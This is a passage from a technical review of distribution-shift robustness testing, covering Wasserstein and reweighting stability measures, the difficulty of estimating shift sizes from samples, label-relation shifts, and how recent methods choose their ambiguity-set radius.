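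Shifting a feature that takes only whole numbers also causes problems. The Adult data code education as a level from 1 to 16, with 16 for a doctorate. Raising everyone by three levels puts people with doctorates at level 19, which doesn't exist. A tree treats level 19 like level 16 because it has no splits above the highest level in its training data. A logistic regression, however, keeps extrapolating. Small shifts can mislead even with trees. Suppose a tree splits at 12.5. Adding 0.4 to everyone's level moves nobody across the split, while adding 0.6 moves everyone at level 12 across. In a real population whose average rises by half a level, some people would move up a whole level and the others would stay put.

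Categories are the hardest case for translation. Models usually receive them in one-hot form, with a separate column for each category that contains 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. To raise the share of self-employed people from 10 to 15 per cent, translation adds 0.05 to the column for everyone. This doesn't change the predictions of a tree that splits at 0.5, so the model would look perfectly stable in the test. Reweighting avoids this problem by giving self-employed people more weight.

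A Wasserstein projection can handle categories if the analyst restricts it to values that exist. It then switches 5 per cent of the people to self-employed. The condition doesn't determine which people switch, as in the earlier example of past defaults, so the analyst should report the range of results over different choices.

Robust training has a related problem, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of categorical features. Twenty yes/no features have more than a million combinations. Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues prove in *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features* that a Wasserstein-robust logistic regression with both numerical and categorical features can still be trained in polynomial time. *It’s All in the Mix* (2023) also gives a polynomial-time solution for problems with mixed features. Categorical features therefore don't rule out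 the Wasserstein approach, though the case studies here don't use these methods.

Il Idrissi and colleagues answer the realism objection by preserving ranks and asking experts in the field to help design each scenario. Preserving ranks avoids many meaningless combinations, but some can remain. In the fire trials, for example, sound waves produce the airflow, and their loudness and frequency are also features. The scenario changes the airflow but not the loudness or frequency, and the device may be unable to produce that combination. An engineer who knows the device could tell whether it can.

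Monteiro and Loubes name a further limitation, which is that their analysis breaks down for models that standardise their inputs. Standardising subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the software recalculates both from the shifted data, a translation by $c$ disappears:

$$\frac{(x+c)-(m+c)}{s}=\frac{x-m}{s}.$$

The model then receives the same inputs as before, and the test shows no change at any $\tau$. To avoid this, they used tree-based and generative models for the tables and left normalisation layers out of the image network. It is simpler to standardise the shifted data with the mean and standard deviation of the training data, as most deployed systems do. If a deployed system recalculates them for each new batch, the flat curve is correct, and the model's predictions will not change even when every applicant's debt has risen by the same amount.

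## Tests that look for the smallest shift that makes a model fail

An analyst can also start from a failure and look for the smallest shift that produces it. A bank might decide that its credit model is unusable once 40 per cent of its decisions are wrong, then ask how little last year's applicants would have to change to reach that point. The stability measure of Blanchet and colleagues finds this smallest change by projecting the test sample onto the set of distributions on which the model's average loss reaches a stated threshold. If the shift can only move data points, this problem is the inverse of finding the worst case in a Wasserstein ball, as shown earlier.

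The bank has to choose a threshold instead of a radius. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, argue that a threshold is easier to choose because engineers can usually say how much error or lost money they would tolerate. They compare the approach to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which people found credible because only an unrealistically strong hidden factor could otherwise have explained the link. The test also needs no data from the new population. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, list stability among the properties researchers study when they have no such data.

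### A price for moving and a price for reweighting

Blanchet and colleagues allow two kinds of change. The recorded values may change, for example through measurement error or because people misreport their circumstances to qualify for a benefit. The mix of people may also change, with some groups becoming more common.

Each test point $x_i$ starts with a weight of 1. A shift may move it to $y_i$ and change its weight to $w_i$, provided that the weights still average 1 and every point keeps its label. The shift costs

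$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\theta_1\,w_i\,\|y_i-x_i\|^2+\theta_2\,\big(w_i\log w_i-w_i+1\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta_1$ sets the penalty for moving points and $\theta_2$ sets the penalty for reweighting them, which the formula measures by relative entropy. The movement term includes $w_i$, so the penalty for moving a point is twice as large if the point ends up with double weight. Blanchet and colleagues keep $1/\theta_1+1/\theta_2$ fixed at 5 in their experiments, so lowering either parameter raises the other.

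The stability of the model is the lowest cost at which the weighted average loss reaches the threshold $t$. As with the other projections, there is a dual with a single unknown multiplier:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda t-\theta_2\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{g_\lambda(x_i)/\theta_2}\Big)\Big\},\qquad g_\lambda(x)=\max_y\big(\lambda\,\ell(y)-\theta_1\|y-x\|^2\big),$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the loss at $y$ with the original label.

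Every shift that reaches the threshold must be at least this large, by the same averaging argument as for the earlier duals. The logarithm comes from choosing the weights that make the shift smallest.

The minimising weights are proportional to $e^{g_\lambda(x_i)/\theta_2}$. In the resulting distribution, which Blanchet and colleagues call the most sensitive distribution, each point moves to the maximiser in $g_\lambda$ and gains weight if it can reach a high loss with little movement. They also give a version that penalises $(w_i-1)^2$ instead of relative entropy, under which some weights can fall to zero, removing those people from the population.

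If $\theta_1$ is infinite, the points stay in place and the weights are proportional to $e^{\lambda\ell(x_i)/\theta_2}$. This is the entropic reweighting described earlier, with the model's loss in place of a feature, and the measure is $\theta_2$ times the one that Namkoong and colleagues study. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) had already built a similar measure for statistical estimates in *The s-value*, with a version that shifts one variable at a time. If $\theta_2$ is infinite, the weights stay equal and the measure is $\theta_1$ times the squared $W_2$ distance to the nearest failing distribution.

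### When every prediction is right or wrong

If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, the search at each point simplifies to

$$g_\lambda(x_i)=\max\big(0,\ \lambda-\theta_1 d_i^2\big),$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to the nearest input that the model gets wrong. As in the earlier worst case for yes/no decisions, each point either stays put or moves just far enough to become an error. The rest of the model's behaviour has no effect on the result.

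With pure reweighting, even these distances drop out. If the model starts with an error rate $e$ below $t$, the cost of reaching $t$ is

$$\theta_2\Big[t\log\frac te+(1-t)\log\frac{1-t}{1-e}\Big],$$

so the measure contains no information beyond the ordinary test error.

Suppose the threshold for failure is an error rate of 40 per cent. Model A gets 5 per cent of the test points wrong, and all the others are at distance 2 from the nearest error. Model B gets only 1 per cent wrong, but its other points are at distance 0.5.

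| Prices | Stability of model A | Stability of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting only, $\theta_2=0.2$ | 0.111 | 0.235 |
| Both, $\theta_1=\theta_2=0.4$ | 0.222 | 0.039 |
| Movement only, $\theta_1=0.2$ | 0.280 | 0.020 |

Model B is twice as stable as model A if only the mix of people changes, but model A is 14 times as stable as model B if only the values change. Reporting a single number therefore requires choosing how much each kind of change matters. Setting $\theta_1 = \theta_2$ isn't neutral either, because $\theta_1$ multiplies a squared distance, which depends on the units of the features, and $\theta_2$ multiplies a relative entropy, which has no units. Measuring every feature in units ten times smaller makes the penalty for the same movement 100 times larger at the same $\theta_1$.

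Blanchet and colleagues show how the penalties on reweighting and moving points affect the test, using 200 points in a plane, 100 from each of two classes, and a logistic regression that separates them. They look for the smallest shift that raises the model's average cross-entropy from 0.1 to 0.5. Reweighting alone puts much of the weight on a few points near the boundary, while moving points alone pushes many of them a long way. With both penalties at 0.4, both kinds of change are moderate, and they consider this the most reasonable test.

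They repeat the exercise with the error rate, raising it from 1 to 30 per cent. The points that move now stop close to the boundary. If points can be reweighted but not moved, the two that the model gets wrong must together carry 30 per cent of the weight, 30 times their original share, which is unlikely in a real population.

### Comparing ways of training a model

The first application compares three ways of training a small neural network with 16 hidden units to predict from 76 features whether a Californian earns more than $50,000 a year. The data are census survey records of 2,000 people for training and another 2,000 for evaluation. One network had ordinary training. Another had the adversarial training of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, which moves each example to increase the loss. The third had tilted training, which gives more influence to the people on whom the model does worst.

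Adversarial training and tilted training both made the network much more stable than ordinary training did. Adversarial training did better when the penalty on movement was small, and tilted training did better when the penalty on reweighting was small. Blanchet and colleagues found the same pattern in data on public health insurance and COVID-19 deaths. In slides from October 2024, they drew a stronger conclusion, that a method designed for one kind of shift may not protect against the other.

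Each method did best on the test that most resembles its own training objective, roughly as one would expect from the formulas. Tilted training minimises an expression of the form $\tau\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\tau}]$, which also appears in the dual for pure reweighting. Adversarial training minimises the average of the penalised loss, which appears in the dual for pure movement.

Blanchet and colleagues also set an extreme failure threshold, an average cross-entropy of 3.0. A model that gives each of the two answers a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of only 0.69. To reach 3.0, a model must typically be confidently wrong, giving the true answer a probability of about 5 per cent. An engineer could defeat this test by limiting the model's probabilities to between 5 and 95 per cent. The loss could then never exceed 2.996, so no shift could reach the threshold and the model's measured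 stability would be infinite, even though its decisions would be unchanged. A threshold on the error rate avoids this problem and is easier to explain to the people who set it.

The estimates became noisier as the penalty on movement rose, mainly because of which people happened to be in the evaluation sample. Namkoong and colleagues prove that some of this noise is unavoidable for pure reweighting when losses have a long tail. If the losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, halving the estimation error at thresholds up to 2 takes about four times as much data, as it does for an ordinary average. At a threshold of 4 it takes about 16 times as much, and no other estimator can do substantially better.

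Namkoong and colleagues also checked whether stability predicts performance after a real shift. They trained gradient-boosted trees and a random forest to predict who uses health care, as an analyst could have done in 2015. The two models were almost equally accurate on 2015 data, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. In this study and another on queues, the designs that the measure ranked as most stable kept performing well across various real and simulated shifts. This is better evidence for the approach than a comparison of stability scores alone, though it covers only reweighting.

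### Finding the features a model depends on

Blanchet and colleagues test a single feature by putting an infinite penalty on moving any other. They did this for logistic regressions and small neural networks on three data sets, with an error threshold of 40 per cent, $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.25$. A low score means that small changes in the feature, combined with reweighting, are enough to make the model fail.

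The public coverage data describe low-income Californians under 65, and the task is to predict whether they have public health insurance. The COVID-19 data cover 6,882 Brazilian patients from February to May 2020, and the task is to predict who died. The table lists each model's three most sensitive features, as Blanchet, Cui and colleagues reported in *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024), the conference version of the paper.

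| Task | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 82% accurate: American Indian, adopted son, cook | 83% accurate: farm worker, American Indian, group housing |
| Public coverage | 71% accurate: born abroad, born in Puerto Rico, American Indian | 67% accurate: armed forces, born in Puerto Rico, American Indian |
| COVID-19 deaths | 69% accurate: weakened immune system, indigenous, aged 40 or under | 70% accurate: aged 70 or over, aged 40 or under, white |

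Logistic regression was less sensitive to its features than the network on the income and COVID-19 data. For income, Blanchet and colleagues attribute this to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler models are preferable. On public coverage the network was less sensitive, which they take to mean that sensitivity depends on both the task and the model. Differences in accuracy would explain all three results more simply, since the more accurate model was less sensitive each time. With a fixed threshold of 40 per cent errors, a more accurate model's error rate has to rise by more before the model counts as failing. On public coverage, reweighting alone brings the logistic regression from 33 to 40 per cent errors with a shift of about 0.0027, while the network starts at 29 per cent and needs 0.0069. Setting the threshold a fixed number of points above each model's own error rate would make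 the comparison fairer.

Ranking features by stability also needs care. In a logistic regression, the distance to the boundary along one feature is inversely proportional to the size of its coefficient, so if features can take any value, this ranking gives the same order as ranking them by coefficient size. All the features in the table are yes/no columns, and some describe small groups. If a group makes up 1 per cent of a training set of 2,000 people, only 20 people determine its coefficient, which may be large by chance. The search can also set a yes/no column to values other than 0 and 1 unless the analyst rules them out.

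Blanchet and colleagues read the sensitivity to the American Indian column as a warning of racial discrimination. They then compared the income network's accuracy across racial groups and found that it was 82 per cent overall but only 72 per cent for the group where it was lowest. This gap is concerning in its own right, but it is a different problem from sensitivity, because a model can depend heavily on race and still be accurate for every group, or ignore race and be inaccurate for one of them. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) links stability and fairness more closely by defining a model as fair if its outputs stay stable when the distribution of a sensitive attribute changes.

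Blanchet and colleagues then retrained the network with adversarial training that perturbed only the American Indian column. Accuracy for the worst-off racial group was well above what the original models achieved, and higher than with adversarial training on all the racial columns. The same happened on the public coverage data. This is the best evidence that the feature scores are useful in practice, but the paper doesn't compare this with training that perturbs some other single racial column, so the gain may come partly from perturbing fewer columns. Accuracy for a small group is also noisy. In their test sample of 5,000 people, a group that makes up 1 per cent has 50 members, and a measured accuracy of 72 per cent has a standard error of about 6 points.

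On the COVID-19 data, the feature test identified age as important, which led to a different remedy. The logistic regression was very accurate for patients under 40 and those aged 70 or over, but it tended to predict survival for the young and death for the old, whatever their other symptoms. Macro F1, a score that counts deaths and survivals equally, was therefore much lower than accuracy in these groups. Training a separate logistic regression for each age group raised macro F1 substantially in both. This remedy is medically plausible, since the signs of danger may differ between a patient of 30 and one of 80.

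### When the search misses a smaller shift

For a linear classifier, the distance to the nearest error has a formula. Blanchet and colleagues show that a standard convex solver can compute the measure exactly for some other losses, such as that of a linear support vector machine. For a neural network, their algorithm searches from the original points, taking several gradient steps at each one to increase the penalised loss, then adjusts the multiplier and repeats. They note that it converges to the right answer if the search at each point is nearly optimal, which nobody can guarantee for a typical network.

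As with the other projections, a search that stops at a local maximum makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose a network gets 10 per cent of the test points wrong, another 30 per cent are only 0.2 away from an error, and the rest are too far away to matter. With coefficients of 1 for moving points and 0.25 for reweighting them, moving the nearby points is a shift of size $0.3\times0.2^2=0.012$ and raises the error rate to 40 per cent. If the gradient search misses those nearby errors, the algorithm can still reach 40 per cent by giving more weight to the points the network already gets wrong, but that shift has size 0.078, so the reported stability is more than six times too high.

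The algorithm gives no warning in this case. Blanchet and colleagues plot the loss during the search and present its convergence to the threshold as evidence that the method is reliable. But convergence shows only that the algorithm has found a shift that makes the model fail, and a much smaller one may exist.

*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the same concern about estimates of how often small perturbations make a model fail, because approximate methods can miss harmful inputs and overstate robustness. The remedy for yes/no errors, as for the worst case, is to replace each $d_i$ with a distance that a verifier has proved safe.

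The problem is worse for language models, where the search covers rewordings of a question. In *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Liu, Li and colleagues applied the measure to eight open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, using 1,000 general questions. Another language model proposed a limited number of rewordings for each question, and GPT-4 judged whether the meaning was the same and whether the answer was wrong. The ranking of the models changed with the weights in the cost formula and with the error threshold. A rewording outside the short list could have caused a failure with a smaller shift, so these scores may also be too high. The published cost formula multiplies the weight by the *similarity* of the original and reworded questions, which is presumably a misprint for distance, because it would count the most different rewordings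 as the smallest shifts.

### Later work that starts from a target

The size of the smallest failing shift doesn't measure how quickly the model gets worse under larger shifts. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) measures this with the model's fragility, defined as the largest ratio, over all shifts, of the loss in excess of its target to the size of the shift. Its method trains classifiers to make fragility small. If the loss has a Lipschitz constant $L$ and meets its target on the reference distribution, the fragility under $W_1$ is at most $L$. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) also starts from an acceptable target but replaces the distance between distributions with the error of an individual prediction.

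Recent evidence supports treating the two kinds of change together. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies cases in which both the population and the way its data are recorded change. Tests estimated a model's performance better when they reproduced both changes than when they reproduced only one. These tests reproduce a given shift and don't search for the smallest harmful one, so they support combining movement and reweighting but not any particular choice of how much each counts toward the size of a shift.

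The smallest shift that makes a model fail may also be an unlikely one. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026) makes this point about a similar measure for statistical conclusions, and treats the choice of distance as part of the scientific claim. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) notes that plausibility also matters in banks' reverse stress tests. For example, a credit model might fail if debts rose slightly for a few hundred applicants near the cutoff and stayed the same for everyone else. That shift is very small in Wasserstein distance, but a more plausible one, such as a rise in interest rates, would affect almost everyone with a variable-rate loan.

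## Whether measured shifts fall inside a ball of known radius

Suppose the bank has a certificate that its average score moves by at most 0.06 under any shift within a $W_1$ distance of 3 points. The certificate is useful this year only if the distribution of this year's applicants lies within 3 points of last year's. Many papers make a similar assumption. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) takes the radius as prescribed and guarantees protection whenever the true test distribution is in the ball. *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* (2026) does the same with a $W_2$ ball. To apply a theorem that leaves the radius as a symbol, the bank needs a numerical value for it.

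### Estimating the distance from two samples

Measuring the distance between last year's sample and this year's works well when there is only one feature. If that feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a sample of 10,000 people is typically about 0.003 from the population in $W_1$, so a shift of 0.02 stands out clearly.

With more features, the sample becomes sparse. Suppose we again draw 10,000 people, with ten independent features each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ten-dimensional balls of radius 0.3 around their points fill at most 15 per cent of the space. At least 85 per cent of the population therefore lies more than 0.3 from everyone in the sample, and any coupling must move that weight more than 0.3. So the sample is more than 0.25 from the population it came from, and a second sample from the same population would typically be more than 0.25 from the first. A real shift that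 added 0.1 to all ten features would have size only $0.1\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$.

More data helps very slowly. Halving the radius of a ten-dimensional ball divides its volume by $2^{10}=1{,}024$, so it takes about a thousand times as many points to cover the space twice as finely. In general, the error falls roughly as $n^{-1/d}$ for $d$ features when $d$ is above 2. To halve the error at $d=10$, the bank would need about 10 million applicants instead of 10,000. (Strongly related features are less of a problem, because the data then lie near a surface with fewer dimensions.)

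An analyst can add a margin for this error. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, study what happens when a company replaces a model with one trained on shifted data. For samples of sizes $n$ and $m$ they use the bound

$$W_1(P,Q)\le W_1(\hat P_n,\hat Q_m)+C_P\Big(\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/d}+C_Q\Big(\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{m}\Big)^{1/d},$$

which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for $d\ge2$, under conditions on the tails. With 10,000 people in each sample, ten features and 95 per cent confidence, each of the two powers is 0.46. The constants $C_P$ and $C_Q$ depend on the unknown distributions. In practice, Anjidani and colleagues compute the first term and treat the others as remainders that vanish with more data, but in ten dimensions they vanish far too slowly to ignore.

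Testing whether any shift has occurred is easier. The analyst pools the two samples, splits the pool randomly in two many times, and checks whether the distance between the original samples exceeds nearly all the distances between the random parts. This can detect a shift, but it doesn't give the upper limit on its size that a certificate requires.

### A smaller radius for sampling error

A much smaller ball is enough if the aim is only to protect a model's average loss against sampling error. The ball then doesn't have to contain the true population.

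For a linear model with weights $w$, the error in the average output is $w$ times the difference between the sample mean and the true mean, which is at most $\|w\|$ times the distance between the two means. The worst case over a ball of radius $r$ adds $r\|w\|$ to the average output, so a radius equal to the distance between the means covers the error for every linear model. In the ten-feature example, this distance is below 0.013 in 95 per cent of samples, whereas a ball that contained the population would need a radius above 0.25. The smaller ball is enough because it contains a copy of the sample translated to the true mean, and every linear model has the same average output on that copy as on the population.

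The distance between the means shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, trace how researchers arrived at radii that shrink at this rate. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn required the ball to contain the population distribution, so their radius shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ when the dimension $d$ exceeds two. Later work obtained a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ for linear models. Blanchet and co-authors then required only that the ball contain some distribution with the same best-fitting parameters as the population, and Gao extended guarantees that avoid the $n^{-1/d}$ rate to a broader class of losses.

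None of this covers a shift that happens after the data are collected. If the bank quadruples its records of last year's applicants, a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ halves and the ball shrinks toward last year's population, but the distance between last year's population and this year's stays the same. Li and colleagues conclude that with a vanishing radius, the method guards against overfitting but does not handle substantial shifts. They name a few results that allow a fixed radius, which the user would have to choose.

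### What the ground metric counts as far

The size of a shift also depends on the ground metric. In the earlier example, brightening a 784-pixel image by 0.1 is a shift of 2.8 in Euclidean distance, 0.1 if the distance is the largest change to any pixel, and 78.4 if it is the sum of the changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the Euclidean distance becomes 714.

Euclidean pixel distance is also a poor guide to how different two images look. Turning eight pixels from black to white moves an image about as far as brightening all of it by 0.1. Shifting a white line, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$. That is more than twice the distance produced by the brightening, although most people would say the picture had hardly changed.

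For tabular data, the distance depends on the units. If the average applicant's debt ratio rises by 5 points and income falls by $2,000, the distance is about 2,000 with income in dollars, and the change in debt ratio contributes almost nothing. With income in thousands of dollars, the distance is about 5.4. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the units, but it also makes a typical difference in age count as much as a typical difference in debt ratio, which may not suit the model.

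*MASH-Bench* (2026) compares four sources of records on mass shootings by averaging the $W_1$ distances for the year of the event, the number of victims and age. The averages run from 1.66 to 9.41, but they are hard to interpret because they mix calendar years, people and years of age. Averaging over single features avoids the sparsity problem, since each distance is one-dimensional, but it does not account for how the features depend on each other. If two features go from rising together to moving in opposite directions, both one-feature distances can be zero while the joint distance is large.

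Anjidani and colleagues call transport between raw pixels "often computationally unstable and semantically meaningless", so they instead compute the distance between features that a network extracts from the images. To relate this distance to the original one, they assume that the feature map neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than fixed factors, and they set the scale factor to 1 by default. A network that condenses thousands of pixels into a few hundred numbers can't satisfy this assumption for all images, because some different images must have the same features.

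If the final prediction depends only on the extracted features, a bound on how it varies with those features is enough, and the shift doesn't have to be measured in pixels. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) takes this approach for a detector of machine-written text. It assumes that the features of each class move by at most a stated $W_1$ distance between testing and use. The features lie on a sphere of radius 1, so no shift can exceed 2, but a distance of 0.1 for one network's features can't be compared with 0.1 for another's.

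### When the relation between inputs and labels changes

Even an exact distance between two populations of inputs doesn't reflect a change in how inputs relate to labels. If employers start cutting jobs, a bank's loan applicants may be less likely to repay than applicants with the same debts and income were last year. A ball over inputs doesn't include this change at any radius. Gokavarapu and colleagues point out that without an assumption about the labels, a bound needs an extra term that nobody can determine from unlabelled data. The bank can't detect the change from this year's applications and has to wait until borrowers repay or default.

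Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how often this happens. They used five tabular data sets from the US census and traffic records, mostly training models in one place and testing them in another. To divide the loss of accuracy into parts, they constructed a shared population of inputs that are common in both places, with density proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two places' input densities. They compared accuracy on this shared population using the first place's labels and using the second's. Because the inputs are the same, any difference comes from the labels. The rest of the drop comes from moving between the shared population and each original one.

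Changes in the label relation accounted for over half the drop in 87 per cent of the 169 population pairs with a drop of more than 8 points. (The paper's introduction gives 80 per cent.) The table shows the pairs examined most closely.

| Prediction task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to the label relation |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
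| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last row is an artificial shift built to change only the inputs. Nearly all the others are shifts between places. Only one is a shift over time, and little of it comes from a change in how labels depend on inputs. A bank that applies a model to next year's customers may be closer to that case, but a single comparison is weak evidence.

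The split also depends on which features the data record. When Liu and colleagues added people's ability to speak English to the income data, the drop from California to Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 points to 2.1, a larger improvement than any choice of radius could have given this model. Much of what had looked like a new relation between inputs and income came from a difference in a feature the model hadn't been given.

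The shifts in older benchmarks are much milder. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on white men in the Adult data and tested it on non-white women, its error was not much higher than that of the best model for non-white women. Tests of Wasserstein projections on the Adult data therefore offer little evidence about shifts like the one to Puerto Rico.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) adds evidence from 7,650 shifts between places on three census tasks. It explains that image researchers seldom encounter Y|X shifts, which are changes in how the label depends on the inputs, because people label a picture of a dog the same way wherever it was taken, whereas tables leave out many causes of the outcome. In a 2025 revision with eight data sets and 172 pairs, Liu and colleagues again found that Y|X shifts were the most common kind. Robust training methods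 did no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and its tuning mattered more than the shape or radius of the ball.

A ball can include label changes if the ground metric puts a price on them. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) uses

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|+\kappa\,\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\},$$

so changing a label adds $\kappa$ to the distance. Suppose the bank expects 9 per cent of labels to change while the inputs stay the same. It needs a $W_1$ radius of at least $0.09\kappa$. But the worst distribution in that ball can use the whole budget to turn 9 per cent of correct predictions into errors, so no valid certificate can promise a drop of less than 9 points. For error rates, choosing the radius amounts to assuming much of the answer.

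Labelled data from the new population would help to set the radius, but would also make the certificate less necessary. With 250 labelled cases, the bank can measure an accuracy of about 80 per cent directly, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Liu and colleagues found that a small labelled sample from the new population "goes a long way" when choosing between models. A certificate is most useful before any labels are available, when there is the least evidence for its radius.

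### Whether larger distances mean larger losses

A distance limits how far accuracy can fall but doesn't predict the actual drop. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tables, makes this point for a classifier with a fixed region of mistakes. Its error rate changes by the same amount as the share of the population in that region.

Suppose the bank's model is wrong about everyone with a debt ratio between 40 and 50 and right about everyone else. The error rate rises by 10 percentage points if a tenth of applicants move from 35 to 45, and falls by the same amount if a tenth move from 45 to 35. Both shifts have a $W_1$ distance of 1 point. *When to Trust a PFN* uses total variation, which measures how much weight moves but not how far, but the direction of a shift matters just as much for Wasserstein distances.

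Even for harmful shifts, the Lipschitz bound can be far above the actual change for a particular model, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) notes. A plot of measured drops against distances should therefore show points scattered below a line, many near zero.

The evidence on real shifts is sparse. In *MASH-Bench*, the Gun Violence Archive is the farthest of the four sources from the rest, with $W_1$ distances of 7.77 to 9.41, and models transfer badly between it and the others. The two closest sources, at 1.66, have a common origin. But the study concludes that distance between the joint distributions doesn't explain the poor transfer by itself. The archive's records also lack information about the people involved, so the models lose inputs they rely on. Six pairs of sources are too few to establish a relation between distance and transfer.

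Anjidani and colleagues report a strong correlation between their score and the measured change in loss on synthetic data and images. The score combines transport distance with how much the old and new models' outputs differ, and the loss is the new model's loss on the old population. A company could use the score to decide which updates to check first, but the result doesn't show that transport distance alone predicts how much a fixed model's performance will decline.

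Their full bound isn't a certificate either. It requires an estimate of the loss's steepest slope that is no smaller than the true value, but they use the 99 per cent quantile of the slopes at sampled points. That quantile can't exceed the steepest slope, so the condition can hold only if the two are equal. The bound also omits how label probabilities vary between inputs, as does the covariate-shift theorem of Gokavarapu and colleagues.

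Accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy afterwards better when only the inputs change. Liu and colleagues ran 22 algorithms with 200 settings each and compared accuracy before and after each shift. Accuracy before the shift explained 84 per cent of the variation afterwards for the artificial age shift and 75 per cent for the shift from 2010 to 2017, but only 19 per cent for incomes in Puerto Rico and 4 per cent for traffic accidents in Oregon. A model that is more accurate before a shift may therefore have no advantage afterwards if the relation between inputs and labels changes.

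### Where recent methods get their radius

A clinical trial with few control patients can borrow controls from an earlier trial, but the earlier patients may have done better or worse for reasons unrelated to the treatment. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Kimura and Tamano, 2026) assumes that the earlier patients lie within a $W_1$ distance $\rho$ of the current ones. Its ground metric adds the difference in outcome to the difference in patient characteristics, so the two groups' average outcomes can differ by at most $\rho$. If the borrowed patients make up a share $w$ of the control group's weight, the test subtracts $w\rho$ from the estimated benefit of the treatment. The method sets $w$ to maximize the worst-case chance of detecting a real benefit.

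The simulations set the radius $\rho$ either to the true difference in average outcomes, which would be unknown in a real trial, or to an estimate equal to 1.5 times the distance between the samples. Each simulated trial had 200 current patients and 500 earlier ones. When the populations were identical, the method with the estimated radius detected a real benefit 77 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when using only current patients and 89 per cent when pooling everyone. As the populations diverged, pooling everyone produced false positives in up to 100 per cent of trials. The new method's false positive rate stayed at or below about 3 per cent, mostly because it stopped using the earlier patients' data.

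The factor of 1.5 was chosen without proof that the result exceeds the true distance. It seems to have worked here, where patients had only two characteristics and the method needs only the difference in average outcomes. With many characteristics, sampling noise would make the estimated distance large even for identical populations, so the method would rarely borrow.

Kimura and Tamano also analysed a real colorectal cancer trial, treating $\rho$ as a value the analyst chooses. Tumours responded in 12.8 per cent of current control patients and 36.7 per cent of earlier ones. At $\rho=0$, the method borrowed the equivalent of 294 earlier patients, and the estimated benefit fell from 15.6 to 6.5 percentage points. At $\rho=0.05$ it borrowed the equivalent of 12, and at 0.10 or more it borrowed none. Kimura and Tamano describe the result at $\rho=0$ as an "optimal balance between efficiency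 and validity".

A radius of zero is hard to accept because it would mean that the two groups are identical. The distance between them must be at least the difference in their average outcomes, which is 0.239 in these data and much too large to be chance. The rule from the simulations would have given a radius of at least 0.36 and no borrowing. Varying the radius is a good way to show how a conclusion depends on it, but the analyst still has to discard values that the data rule out.

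Some methods give a set of answers, called a prediction set, that should contain the true one with, say, 90 per cent probability. They score how badly the model did on past cases and set a threshold that 90 per cent of future scores should fall below. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known limit on how far the scores can shift. Under $W_\infty$, no quantile of the scores can move by more than this limit, so raising the threshold by the same amount is enough to maintain the 90 per cent probability. The score is a single number, which avoids the sparsity of data with many features, but the limit is an assumption.

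They also derive a radius for sampling error alone. For $K$ past scores on a bounded interval and a failure probability of $\beta$, it is

$$r=\frac1m\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2K}},$$

where $m$ is the lowest density of the scores anywhere on the interval. With 1,000 scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the radius is 0.043 if the scores are evenly spread. If the density drops to 0.01 somewhere, the radius is 4.3, more than four times the length of the whole interval. Long and colleagues acknowledge that analysts seldom know $m$, so they usually tune the radius instead and give up the guarantee. The alternative, conformal prediction, raises the percentage instead of the threshold. In this example, it would use the 93.9 per cent quantile in place of the 90 per cent one, with no unknown constant. Without further assumptions, that correction doesn't cover a later shift either.

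Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*, don't set a radius. They train an invertible network to map new data onto the old distribution, form a prediction set there and map it back. Their reason is a bound on the average error in coverage,

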